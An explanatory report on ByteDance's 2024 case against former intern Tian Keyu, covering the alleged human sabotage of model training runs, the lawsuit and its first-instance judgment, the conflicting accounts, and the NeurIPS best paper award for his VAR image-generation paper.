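# The ByteDance intern training-sabotage case and the lawsuit against Tian Keyu

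## What did ByteDance say its intern did, and what has the court decided?

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed Tian Keyu, an intern it accused of deliberately disrupting the training of AI models. Tian was a graduate student at Peking University and had worked at ByteDance since 2021. He belonged to its commercial technology team, which develops advertising technology. ByteDance sued him that November for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Within two weeks, a paper on which he was first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A Beijing court has since ordered him to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, and the company has appealed. Tian admits that he stopped another intern's programs but disputes most of the other accusations, while a group of former colleagues allege sabotage on a larger scale than the company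 has described.

### Training runs and how they fail

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the long computation that sets them. The software runs the model on a batch of examples from the training data and measures how far the outputs are from what they should be. This measure of error is called the loss. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch, repeating the process many thousands of times. Engineers monitor the loss during the run. It normally falls, quickly at first and then slowly. MindStudio's *Foundation Model Training Accuracy Debugging Guide* lists sudden jumps in the loss among the main symptoms of a faulty run, together with "NaN" ("not a number") values, which appear when a calculation has failed.

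Nearly all of this arithmetic happens on GPUs, processors that do many simple calculations at once. GPUs are expensive, and a research team's share of them limits what it can attempt. One GPU is far too slow for a large model, so engineers link many machines into a cluster and divide a single run among them. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a paper by ByteDance's own engineers, describes training one language model on more than 10,000 GPUs.

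The machines in a cluster have to exchange results constantly, because each needs the others' corrections before it can go on, so a few slow ones can hold up all the rest. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, a paper by ByteDance researchers, found that failing hardware was not always the cause of such delays.

Because training runs break, engineers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at intervals. They can restart a crashed run from the latest checkpoint instead of from the beginning, but they lose the work done since then. If 1,000 GPUs have been running for an hour and a half since the last save, a crash loses 1,500 GPU-hours of work, and the team also spends time finding the fault.

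Crashes of this sort are routine. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists processor errors, NaN values and hung jobs as common failures in large runs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, with no saboteur involved. The Chinese business site Huxiu cites that count in its essay on the Tian case, *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026). Repeated failures are therefore poor evidence of sabotage by themselves. Even when someone has admitted interfering, it is hard to tell which hours were lost to sabotage and which the cluster would have lost anyway.

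### The dismissal, the rumours and the company's two statements

The dismissal drew little public attention for about two months. Then, on 18 October 2024, a message spread through several groups on WeChat, China's main messaging service. According to Wu, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, the message said that an intern had got into a leading technology company's large-model training and inserted destructive code, making the results unreliable. It also said that over 8,000 GPUs were affected and that losses were in the tens of millions of dollars. Wu wrote that the Chinese news outlet Jiemian had reported that the intern was a doctoral student angry about how his team shared out its resources. Jiemian also reported that he had exploited a weakness in Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to slip code into models that his colleagues used.

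ByteDance answered the next day on Toutiao, its own news platform. In this October clarification it did not name the intern. It confirmed that there had been serious misconduct and disputed the scale, as Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, reported for the South China Morning Post. Futurism and Quinn, in *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference*, quoted further passages in translation. Set side by side, the rumours and the company's answers look like this:

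| What circulated | What ByteDance answered | What ByteDance left unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| An intern had sabotaged model training | Confirmed: he "maliciously interfered" with training tasks | The method, the motive and the name of the project |
| The sabotage hit more than 8,000 GPUs | Denied as "seriously exaggerated" | The true number |
| Losses came to $10 million or more | Denied in the same phrase | Any estimate of its own |
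| The sabotage reached the company's main AI models | Denied: he disrupted a research project of the commercial technology team, and did not affect formal commercial projects, online services or the company's large models | How much work the research project lost |
| The intern came from the AI Lab, a separate research unit | Denied: he had interned only in the commercial technology team, and his social media profile was wrong | His identity |

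ByteDance's denial of the two figures is weaker than it may look. The company could truthfully call them seriously exaggerated whether the real numbers were half as large or a hundredth as large, and it offered nothing to narrow the range. Its statement about the main models is much more specific, but ByteDance was describing its own systems and had good reason to reassure users of Doubao, the chatbot built on those models, which was competing for users at the time. Still, nothing reported since contradicts that statement. Even the former colleagues, who accuse Tian of much more than the company did, place the damage in research projects and not in Doubao.

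Some of the confusion over the money comes from translation. ByteDance was rejecting a rumour of losses of 上千万美元, which means ten million dollars or more. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news portal Phoenix, quotes the original phrase. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* gave the figure in the same rumour as more than $10 million, Chen as tens of millions, and Wu in one place as "millions".

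At least one prominent headline presented the rumour as fact. In the body of the Fortune article *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, Rogelberg (2024) attributed the claim of up to $10 million in damage to posts on Chinese social media and described the sum as alleged. But the headline ended by saying that the intern had "caused $10 million in damages", a figure that ByteDance had denied two days earlier and that nobody had documented.

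On 5 November 2024 ByteDance sent all staff an internal disciplinary notice, the fourth from its ethics committee that year, which included some details it had left out in October. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (凤凰网科技, Phoenix's technology desk, 2026) summarizes the notice. The company now identified the former intern by surname only, as "Tian", and dated his conduct to June and July 2024. It said that he had attacked a research project's training tasks by writing and altering code because he was dissatisfied with how resources were allocated in the team, and that this had wasted resources. It had ended his internship agreement and notified his university and two industry alliances against fraud and dishonesty.

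By November the company had itself asserted a period, a means and a motive, two of which matched the October rumours. It still gave no GPU count or monetary figure. The notice is an employer's finding about someone it had already dismissed, and Tian contests it. He says he interfered for about ten days and denies that he was short of computing power.

### What ByteDance asked the court for

ByteDance did not sue at first. In its October clarification, it said it had passed the matter to the intern's university. Company insiders told 凤凰网科技 that ByteDance had left discipline to the university because Tian was a student, but that while the university was handling the case, he repeatedly denied responsibility, said another intern had done it, and complained to the police about false rumours. They said the company concluded that he saw no fault in what he had done, and sued to show that it was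 serious and to deter others. Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, reported the company's reason more briefly, as Tian's refusal to acknowledge how serious his actions were.

The fuller version comes from unnamed employees of ByteDance, a party to the suit. Tian disputes the most damaging part of it. In a podcast interview released in October 2026, he said he had never tried to blame anyone else, and that he went to the police, after checking with the company, to find out who had written the posts about him.

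The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing formally accepted the suit on 25 November 2024. Acceptance means only that the court has registered a claim and will hear it. ByteDance asked for three things:

- 8 million yuan in damages;
- 20,000 yuan for reasonable expenses;
- a public apology.

Reuters reporters Mo and Goh noted that lawsuits between Chinese companies and their employees are common, but that a claim of this size against an intern was unusual. According to TechNode, legal experts thought the sum was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. The reports of the suit give no breakdown of the sum.

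If renting one GPU costs $2 an hour, dividing each sum by $2 gives a rough figure for GPU-hours. Dividing that figure by the number of GPUs and by 24 gives days of cluster time. The $2 rate is an assumed round number, not a quoted 2024 price.

| Sum | GPU-hours at $2 | Days on 1,000 GPUs | Days on 8,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), the claim | 550,000 | 23 | 2.9 |
| $10 million, the rumour | 5,000,000 | 208 | 26 |

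At $4 an hour, every figure in the table halves. The period in the November notice, June and July, has 1,464 hours. At the assumed price of $2 an hour, the claim would pay for about 375 GPUs running uselessly day and night through both months, and the rumoured loss for about 3,400. This is an illustration, not a finding about what happened. It leaves out the time engineers spent looking for the fault, and a company that owns its GPUs does not pay the rental price for them. The rumour's two numbers are consistent with each other, since 8,000 GPUs standing idle for a little under four weeks would come to $10 million, but that consistency does not make the rumour more likely to be true.

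### The first-instance judgment

The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan (roughly $69,000) for breach of contract, according to Bloomberg reporters who reviewed the ruling and whose account 凤凰网科技 relayed on 8 October 2026. A second 凤凰网科技 article, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), added that the court had refused ByteDance's claims for 8 million yuan in tort damages and a public apology. Tian described the same outcome on the podcast and called the award fair.

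The difference between tort and breach of contract is important for understanding this result. A tort is a civil wrong that exists whether or not the two sides had an agreement. Under article 1165 of China's Civil Code, someone who through fault infringes another's rights or interests and causes damage is liable for it. A claimant has to prove four things: that the defendant did the act, that the claimant suffered damage, that the act caused the damage, and that the defendant was at fault. Damage and causation are hard to prove in a case about training runs. The company would have to show what the wasted computing was worth, and that it was wasted by the intern's code rather than by one of the ordinary failures that interrupt any large run.

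A claimant suing for breach of contract must show that a valid contract existed, that it imposed a duty, and that the other side failed to perform that duty (article 577). The claimant generally does not have to prove fault. Compensation is based on the loss, but article 584 limits it to what the party in breach foresaw or should have foreseen when making the contract. The parties may also agree in advance on a sum or a formula for calculating compensation. If a single act both breaches a contract and harms the other side's property, article 186 lets the injured party choose which kind of liability to pursue.

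The court's refusal to award the 8 million yuan does not mean it found that Tian did no harm, because a tort claim can fail on any one of its elements, or for reasons unrelated to whether the act took place. The award for breach also does not confirm all of ByteDance's account, because a court can find that an intern broke his agreement without deciding how many runs he disrupted or for how long. The full judgment was still unpublished on 16 October 2026, according to *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet 字母榜 that compared the competing accounts. Until the judgment is published, the public will not know which duty the court held Tian to have broken or why it refused the rest of ByteDance's claims.

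Reports also conflict about his wages. Bloomberg reported that the court ordered Tian to pay the 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his pay from ByteDance. 虎嗅 and 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, also treat the loss of his wages for three years of internship as a further penalty. But Tian said on the podcast that the 500,000 yuan "exactly equals" his three years of intern wages plus part of the company's legal costs, which suggests that the wages are part of the award, not an addition to it. If wages make up most of the 500,000 yuan, counting them twice would nearly double what the case costs him. Bloomberg's reporters had the ruling in front of them, which lends their account some weight, but Tian has read it too, and a one-line summary of a judgment can easily make one order look like two.

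### The appeal, and the question of criminal liability

ByteDance appealed, and 字母榜 reported on 16 October 2026 that the appeal was still pending. Chinese civil cases normally end after two instances. The second-instance court may uphold the first judgment, change it, or set it aside and send the case back. Its own judgment is final unless there is a retrial, which is rare. A first-instance judgment has no legal force while it is under appeal, so the order to pay 500,000 yuan was not yet binding in mid-October 2026. The appeal judges could still raise the sum or rule differently on the tort claim.

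The Haidian court was deciding a company's civil claim for money and an apology, so its judgment does not settle whether anyone committed a crime. 杨 reads too much into the judgment in writing that the court had classed the conduct as a breach of contract that fell short of a crime. In Chinese criminal cases, the police investigate and the procuratorate, the state prosecution service, decides whether to bring charges. Guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant need only show that a fact is highly probable. Chinese criminal law contains offences that can cover deliberate damage to computer systems or to a business's operations. The legal experts in TechNode's summary thought in November 2024 that ByteDance might pursue criminal charges if the evidence showed intentional damage. In their October 2026 coverage, neither 凤凰网科技 nor 字母榜 reports any criminal charge against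 Tian.

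## What happened to the training runs, and where do the accounts conflict?

Tian first told his side at length on 12 October 2026, when the Chinese podcast elsewhere别处发生 released an interview with him. Former colleagues responded on GitHub less than 13 hours later with a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters, according to Huxiu's essay of 13 October. ByteDance's November notice gives a third account. All three accounts agree that Tian deliberately interfered with training in 2024, but they agree on little else.

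| | November notice | Tian on the podcast | Colleagues' statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June to July 2024 | About five times in roughly ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| Targets | Training tasks of a team research project | One intern's programs and nobody else's | LlamaGen, an image project, then Goku, a video project |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A program that stopped or stalled jobs, which he had GPT write | Altering software and files that the runs depended on, and stopping parts of runs |
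| Motive | Discontent over how the team shared out resources | Anger at an intern who was shutting down other people's jobs | He was very short of computing power |
| Conduct during the search for the fault | Nothing | Nothing on the search itself; he says he apologized afterwards | He sat in the debugging meetings and used what he heard there |

### Tian's account

Tian says the trouble began when a new intern, whom he calls only "A", joined the team in 2024. By his account, A first held on to GPUs that other people needed, then began stopping their programs, and picked on the quieter members of the group. Tian does not count himself among the victims. 字母榜 reports that he remembers a colleague who was about to go home without submitting any jobs because A would only shut them down. He says team members complained to their leader but nothing changed.

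As the longest-serving intern in the group, he decided to act on his own. He had GPT write a program, and he went into A's jobs and stalled or stopped them by hand. He wanted the cluster to take back the GPUs A held beyond a fair share so that others could use them.

On the podcast, Tian called this "simple justice" but also immature and wrong. He accepts that he broke company rules, damaged A's experiments and wasted other people's time, but he rejects the word 投毒 ("poisoning"), which the Chinese press uses for the case. In machine learning, poisoning means corrupting data or a model so that the model learns the wrong thing. Stopping a job wastes time, but its owner can usually restart it from the last checkpoint with the model undamaged. If Tian did only what he describes, his objection to the word is fair.

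In the reports by 字母榜 and 凤凰网科技, Tian is the only source for the accusation against A. When the host asked whether A's shutdowns were like Tian's, Tian replied that A had administrator rights and was more open about it. That complicates the accusation, because an administrator who stops other people's jobs may be abusing the position or may be making room for work that managers have put first. Nothing published so far establishes which A was doing.

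### LlamaGen, Goku and the symptoms

LlamaGen was a small, intern-led research project that generated images autoregressively, predicting each piece of a picture from the pieces before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. VAR, the method in Tian's prize-winning paper, is also autoregressive. ByteDance launched Goku, a larger team project to generate video, in April 2024, two months after OpenAI showed its video generator Sora. Goku used diffusion, in which a model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a picture.

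The colleagues date the first sabotage to March. LlamaGen relied on a separate language model, T5, to turn image captions into numbers, and Tian supplied the material for this step. The colleagues allege that he had corrupted it, so that LlamaGen's text-to-image training went badly whatever its author tried. The problem disappeared when the author downloaded a fresh copy of T5 from Hugging Face, the site that press reports in 2024 had described as how the saboteur got in. Nobody suspected at the time that a person was responsible. As evidence, the colleagues reproduce what they say is Tian's entry from that month in ByteDance's internal code archive.

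The colleagues say Goku became the main target between May and July. At first, its runs broke off every day or two. Later they could barely last two or three hours, and the loss jumped so often that the team could not run a meaningful experiment. The colleagues attribute this to changes in PyTorch, the open-source library the runs depended on. They say the changes affected the order of the training data, the step that updates the model's parameters and the communication between machines. They describe results that nobody could reproduce, sudden jumps in the loss and jobs that hung, which are symptoms that fit those parts of the process.

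### Why one machine can ruin a run across many

In the simplest form of training on a cluster, every machine holds a copy of the model and calculates a correction from its own share of the data. All the machines then apply the average of these corrections. If one process dies or fails to take part, the rest wait until the software times out and someone restarts the job. On 100 machines with eight GPUs each, one missing process can leave 799 GPUs idle.

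A machine that returns wrong numbers can do more lasting damage than one that returns none. Suppose that 99 machines produce corrections of size 1 and the last produces one of size 1,000, all in the same direction. The average is (99 + 1,000) / 100, or about 11, so every copy of the model takes a step about 11 times too large. The loss may jump, and if it does not come back down, the team has to return to a checkpoint from before the error.

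Failing hardware produces much the same symptoms. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), following the colleagues' statement, says the same program ran on a hundred machines and behaved normally on all but one, which also behaved normally after a restart. A fault that affects one machine and then disappears suggests a bad memory chip or a loose cable, because a mistake in shared code usually shows up on every machine and recurs when the run is repeated. Large runs also break down often without interference, so the engineers had good reason to check the hardware first.

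Intermittent faults also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If crashes come at random, once every two days on average, a run has about a 61% chance of getting through the next day without one even if the repair did nothing. The engineers would have to wait six days without a crash to bring that chance down to 5%. 凤凰网科技 likewise says that when training recovered after a change, the team still could not be sure it had solved the problem.

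During the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched the runs in shifts around the clock and met every morning and evening to hand over. The colleagues say that Tian was in the debugging chat group throughout and attended the meetings, and that he learned there what they had found and suspected and changed his code in response. It never occurred to them that one of the people searching might be responsible. According to Huxiu's essay of 13 October, the repeated failures made many of them doubt their own technical judgement.

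ByteDance's chat and meeting records would show whether he attended the meetings. To show that he used what he heard, someone would have to compare dated changes in his files with what people said there. The press reports of the statement don't mention such a comparison.

### The discovery on 30 and 31 July

According to the colleagues' account, which 字母榜 summarizes in most detail, the search ended almost by accident. On the morning of 30 July, a team member examining the software on one machine noticed that someone had altered the PyTorch code that feeds data into training. The team reported this the same day and checked the machine's login records, which showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in. When the team leader asked Tian why he had logged in, he said he had just wanted to study the code. The team had no other direct evidence and left the matter there for the day.

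On 31 July another team member found a large number of files in Tian's personal directory that looked like tools for disrupting training. Everyone working on debugging stopped their other work and compared the files with the faults of the previous months. ByteDance's security staff then questioned Tian, and the company dismissed him in August.

The login record places Tian on the machine, which by this account he did not deny, but it does not show who changed the code. The files would be much stronger evidence because they would connect him with the method. However, according to the colleagues' description in Huxiu, the group's shared storage let members read and write files in each other's directories, to avoid keeping several copies of very large data. If Tian's directory was on that storage, somebody else could in principle have put files in it. Tian has not publicly suggested that anyone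 did, and records of who created each file and when could probably rule it out.

ByteDance's conclusion is some evidence of what happened, because its security staff questioned Tian and had access to the company's systems. Three months later, the company accused him of altering code as well as writing it. Tian admits only to having a program written to stop or stall jobs. The company's account of the method is therefore closer to the colleagues' account than to his, though it covers a much shorter period than theirs. The company has not explained this difference. It may have limited the notice to what it could prove, or preferred to describe a smaller incident.

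Tian says little about how the team discovered him. He remembers quickly losing his access, even to Feishu, the company's messaging app. He also says that he explained the whole affair at a large online meeting at the end of July and "solemnly" apologized to everyone present. If his dates and the colleagues' are both right, he confessed to something within about a day of the discovery. People at the meeting would know whether he confessed to stopping five jobs or to months of tampering.

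### Do the motives fit?

When a job is stopped, the cluster's scheduling software normally returns its GPUs to the common pool for others to use. A stalled job usually keeps its GPUs idle until a person or a time limit ends it. Tian says he both stopped and stalled jobs. Stalling them would have helped his colleagues only if the cluster reclaimed idle GPUs, and stopping them would not have helped if A had resubmitted them.

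Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) goes further, arguing that the alleged tampering used up computing power instead of freeing it, which contradicts the story that Tian was standing up for weaker teammates. The argument is right about the tampering, since someone who wanted GPUs for his friends would hardly spend months spoiling runs that continued to occupy them. But it assumes that the colleagues' account is true, so it cannot prove that account.

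ByteDance's account of the motive overlaps with Tian's. Tian told Bloomberg that he had shut down the programs to free computing power for other researchers, as 凤凰网科技 relayed on 8 October. An intern who thought A was taking GPUs from other people would also be discontented with how the team allocated its resources, which is the motive ByteDance gives. Tian denies that he was short of computing power himself, while the colleagues say he was very short. He was then in charge of a text-to-image version of VAR that used more than a thousand GPUs, but he could still have wanted more.

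The events of June and July support the company's account. Goku and VAR had roughly equal shares of GPUs when Goku began in April. In June, while three ByteDance teams were working on video, the Chinese video app Kuaishou released a rival video generator, Kling. Management decided to concentrate its effort, and GPUs began to move to Goku, which also had priority for newly rented ones.

The colleagues' longer timeline fits less well. They say Goku was affected from May, before that shift, and LlamaGen from March, before Goku existed. LlamaGen used fewer than 100 GPUs, so taking all of them would have added less than a tenth to a project with over a thousand. The colleagues also write that LlamaGen was not yet part of any large competition for computing power. Tian's motive explains March no better, since, as Z Finance observes, there was no monopoly on GPUs to protest against then. LlamaGen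 and VAR were pursuing similar ideas, so a research rivalry is possible, but nobody has produced evidence of one. Without a convincing motive, the case for sabotage in March has to rest on the code archive entry and on who made it.

### Could five stopped jobs explain the faults?

If Goku's runs had stopped only once every two days during the 91 days from 1 May to 30 July, there would have been about 45 interruptions, and the colleagues say the rate became far worse. The five occasions Tian admits to would be at most about a ninth of the total. Either ordinary failures caused nearly all the rest, or someone did much more than Tian says he did.

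His claim to have touched only one person's programs may also be wrong, because if any of the jobs he stopped were part of a shared run, he would have halted other people's work too, whatever he intended. This might narrow the gap between the accounts a little, but it would not explain the jumps in the loss, or why LlamaGen recovered after its author replaced one file. Huxiu similarly concludes that stopping or stalling one person's tasks cannot account for code that quietly corrupted training.

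The most useful comparison would be with the failure rate in August, when Tian no longer had access. A sudden improvement in Goku's runs would count heavily against him, while a similar failure rate would suggest that hardware or ordinary software faults had caused much of the earlier failure. The press reports of the colleagues' statement give no failure rate for that month.

### Who vouches for the colleagues' statement?

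字母榜 counts five people named at the end of the statement, including two joint first authors of the Goku paper, the LlamaGen paper's first author and someone who interned at the same time as Tian. 凤凰网科技 named only three, perhaps because it saw an earlier version. It described the version it saw as circulating among a small group.

It also made the only outside check that any of these outlets reports. It established from the three people's GitHub profiles that all had been interns at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors on Goku, and it took this as partial confirmation that the document was authentic. The check shows that these people were in a position to know what happened, but it does not test the login records, the code or the dates. 凤凰网科技 also found a ByteDance employee who gave much the same account on social media, though that person may have drawn on the same sources.

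There are still reasons to take the statement seriously. People who put their names to an accusation this specific risk a defamation suit if it is false. The group had also made the sabotage allegation public before the podcast, according to 凤凰网科技, which notes that the new element in 2026 was an allegation about a demonstration of VAR. But they are not neutral witnesses. They say they lost months of work to Tian, and they urge potential investors in his new company to check the original records first. 字母榜 added on 16 October that the five had not yet spoken publicly about the affair themselves, and that no court was known to have ruled on the statement's allegations.

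ByteDance holds the records that could settle much of this disagreement. Neither the company nor Tian had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网科技 published its report on 13 October. 杨 reported on 14 October that Tian had still not replied, and Z Finance reported the same on 15 October.

### Did Tian blame someone else in 2024?

One source other than the ByteDance insiders is a screenshot that spread through WeChat groups in October 2024, which Huxiu described in an essay on 13 October. In it, a message attributed to Tian said that he had left ByteDance after finishing his paper, and that someone else had taken the opportunity to exploit a loophole, change the code and blame him.

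On the podcast, Tian said the claim that he had shifted the blame was "completely" untrue and that he had never denied his conduct. He said that not owning up to one's actions was against his values. At the end of the interview, he swore at the host's request that he had told the truth, and said that if he had lied, his research should suffer for the rest of his life.

Some of this conflict may arise because each side means something different by a denial. Tian could have rejected the exaggerated rumours of October 2024, even in his complaint to the police, without denying that he had stopped A's jobs. He says he never told the company that he had done nothing wrong, only that he was not the villain the rumours described.

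That would explain repeated denials, but not naming another culprit. If the screenshot is genuine, his podcast answer is false. Nobody has publicly authenticated it, and the insiders remain anonymous. Peking University and the Beijing police may each have a record of what he told them in 2024, but neither has published one.

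## How did the same intern's paper win a NeurIPS best paper award?

Tian won the prize for research he did at ByteDance before his dismissal. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, by Tian, Jiang and colleagues, appeared online in April 2024. It introduced VAR, a method that generates images in far fewer steps than earlier autoregressive models.

### Predicting a picture from coarse to fine

VAR and the older methods both begin by turning a picture into codes. A network compresses a 256-by-256-pixel picture into a 16-by-16 grid in which each cell describes one patch. It then replaces each cell's contents with the closest match from a list of 4,096 codes, leaving 256 codes for a second model to learn to predict.

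Older models predict them in reading order, from the top left to the bottom right. The probability of a whole picture x is then a product with one factor for each patch, where the upright bar means "given":

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x₂₅₆ | x₁, …, x₂₅₅)

Reading order suits sentences better than pictures. A patch is as closely related to the patch below it as to the one above, but the model must generate it before the one below exists. For the same reason, such a model can't fill in the top of a picture when given the bottom. It is also slow, because it must run its 256 steps one at a time.

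VAR predicts the whole picture very coarsely, then again at finer and finer scales. If r₁ is the coarsest grid of codes and r_K the finest, the product has one factor for each scale:

p(r₁, …, r_K) = p(r₁) × p(r₂ | r₁) × … × p(r_K | r₁, …, r_K₋₁)

The first grid is a single code covering the entire picture. Each later grid records what the coarser ones left out, and a decoder enlarges them all to full size and adds them up. The model picks every code in a grid at once, so each grid takes one step. The drawback is that it picks each code independently of the others in the same grid, so only the coarser grids keep them consistent.

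Tian and colleagues report ten steps for a picture of this size but do not list the grids. *FlexVAR* (2025), which describes a later variant, lists ten grids with sides of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 13 and 16. The squares of those numbers add up to 680 codes. The VAR paper reports training on 305 billion codes over 350 passes through 1.28 million pictures, which also works out to about 680 codes per picture in each pass. So VAR produces 680 codes in ten steps, compared with 256 codes in 256 steps for the older method.

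The paper also compares how the amount of calculation grows with the side of the grid, n. It puts the older method at n⁶ and VAR at n⁴, so doubling the side would multiply the older method's work by 64 and VAR's by 16. This comparison favors VAR because it assumes that the older model recalculates the relation between every pair of earlier patches at each step. If the software stores those results, as language models normally do, the older method's work also grows as n⁴, and VAR's advantage comes from running so few steps in sequence.

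### The ImageNet results

The team tested VAR on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The model receives a category, such as "volcano", and generates a picture to match. The main score is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers. For each set, software then calculates the mean of those lists, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together:

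FID = |μ_real − μ_generated|² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_generated − 2(Σ_real Σ_generated)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance would score zero.

| Model | Parameters | Steps | FID | Time (VAR = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN, patch by patch | 227 million | 256 | 18.65 | 19 |
| ViT-VQGAN, patch by patch, best outputs only | 1.7 billion | 1,024 | 3.04 | over 24 |
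| DiT-XL/2, diffusion | 675 million | 250 | 2.27 | 45 |
| L-DiT-3B, diffusion | 3 billion | 250 | 2.10 | over 45 |
| VAR | 2 billion | 10 | 1.92 | 1 |
| VAR, best outputs only | 2 billion | 10 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Real photographs held back from training | – | – | 1.78 | – |

The paper's headline result is an improvement in FID from 18.65 to 1.73, with generation about 20 times faster. Its baseline, VQGAN, dates from 2021 and has about a ninth as many parameters as the VAR model it is compared with. The 1.73 also relies on rejection sampling, which means generating extra pictures and discarding the weaker ones. In a fairer test of the idea, the team changed the prediction method but kept the model at roughly its original size. That change alone lowered FID from 18.65 to 5.22 and cut generation time to 1.3% of the baseline's. Known refinements lowered FID to 3.30, and a larger model accounted for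 the rest of the improvement.

VAR's best FID was 1.73, compared with 3.04 for the best patch-by-patch model in the table. Its improvement over diffusion was smaller, but its speed advantage over diffusion is much harder to dispute. Real photographs scored 1.78, slightly worse than VAR's best result, which suggests that FID can't separate models well at this level.

The team also trained 12 models of different sizes and found that the error fell along a smooth curve as model size increased. On the finest grid, the error was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.23, so doubling that number cut the error by about 15%. Language models follow similar curves, which researchers use to estimate how much better a larger model will perform before they train it.

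### Outside use and later versions

ByteDance published VAR's code and trained weights through its open-source account, FoundationVision. The project page, FoundationVision's *VAR* (2024), lists a score of 1.97 for the largest released model for 256-pixel pictures, or 1.80 with rejection sampling, slightly worse than the paper's 1.92 and 1.73. It also has instructions for generating and scoring 50,000 pictures, so outsiders can repeat the measurement. The page links to more than 30 projects that use or adapt VAR, some for medical scans, 3D objects and robot control. These projects are good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence for the exact scores, since a group can build on VAR without retraining its largest model from scratch.

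In December 2024, ByteDance researchers released a version that generates pictures from written descriptions. In *Infinity* (2024), they report that, by their own assessment at the time, it matched or surpassed leading diffusion models. *InfinityStar* (2025) extends the approach to video. According to Huxiu's essay of 13 October, both papers were selected for oral presentations, which conferences reserve for a small share of accepted work.

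Other researchers have focused on how much memory and computing power VAR needs. *MVAR* (2025) criticizes coarse-to-fine models for using a lot of both, and argues that each grid depends mainly on the one just before it, so consulting all the earlier grids is mostly unnecessary. The problem grows quickly with picture size. On FlexVAR's lists, going from 256 to 512 pixels a side raises the total from 680 codes to 2,233, and the final step has to compare about 13 times as many pairs of codes. *SparVAR* (2026) proposes skipping many of those comparisons without retraining the model. The VAR approach was still in active use in October 2026, when *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) examined how recognizable details enter a picture as the scales get finer.

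### The award and the objections to it

News of the prize, an honour ByteDance shared, came out days after the Haidian court accepted the company's suit against the paper's first author on 25 November 2024. Leiphone, a Chinese technology site, dates the news to 4 December in its profile *当年「字节投毒实习生」田柯宇* (2026), and TechNode reported it on 5 December. The South China Morning Post noted speculation about whether the lead author was the intern ByteDance had dismissed. It also reported that the conference had accepted more than 50 papers from ByteDance that year.

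In the official announcement of 10 December, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards*, Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues (2024) explain that the conference's chairs nominated and approved the members of the committees that chose the winners. The main-track committee, eight people led by Marco Cuturi, picked two best papers and two runners-up. Cuturi and colleagues write that the committees considered all accepted papers equally and decided "based on the scientific merit of the papers", without separately considering "authorship or other factors", in keeping with blind review.

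Huxiu presents this as NeurIPS's reply to questions about Tian, but the announcement does not mention him or the lawsuit and describes a procedure that applied to every paper. The committee praised VAR's efficiency, experiments and scaling results. The paper claims that VAR surpasses diffusion models, but the committee called VAR's results only "competitive".

An anonymous appeal, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, urged the research community to reconsider the prize and ByteDance to retract the paper. It accepted that the paper was "technically sound", but argued that NeurIPS's mission statement commits the conference to "the highest ethical standards", and that honouring someone who sabotaged colleagues would teach young researchers that good results excuse misconduct. It added that the controversy drew attention away from the other winners. According to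 Leiphone, complaints about research ethics also filled VAR's public code page.

The committee had practical reasons to leave conduct out. It had no access to ByteDance's logs and could not question witnesses, and in December 2024 no court had ruled on the case. Tian also had four co-authors, and the appeal contains no accusations against them. Blind review is a weaker reason, because it protects authors from prejudice only while reviewers decide whether to accept a paper. By the time of the awards, the names on this paper had been public for months, so the committee could choose to disregard who wrote it but could hardly claim not to know.

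The case for withdrawing the prize would be much stronger if the alleged misconduct were proved to have helped produce the research, because the paper would have benefited in part from the harm done to competing projects. The anonymous writers allege that Tian hacked into company GPU resources to advance VAR. Tian calls the claim that he seized resources to complete the paper "purely rumour", 字母榜 reports.

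The dates partly support him. The paper was online in April 2024, before the interference that ByteDance dates to June and July, and before the period when Goku was allegedly the main target. Only the alleged tampering with LlamaGen in March came earlier, and that project had fewer than 100 GPUs. But the conference version could have included later experiments, and the text-to-image project that followed VAR needed far more computing power than LlamaGen had.

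Unlike withdrawing a prize, retracting a paper is mainly meant to warn readers that its findings are unreliable, and by the appeal's own account these findings are sound. NeurIPS could have honoured the work without celebrating its first author in person, but the appeal does not include that option. In October 2026, the press still described VAR as a NeurIPS best paper.

### The allegation about PixArt

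In October 2026 the former colleagues made another accusation, about the text-to-image version of VAR that Tian was developing in 2024. They allege that a demonstration he set up for the team was running PixArt instead of VAR, and they say the team found this in a review after his dismissal. PixArt is a publicly available text-to-image model that uses diffusion, the rival approach.

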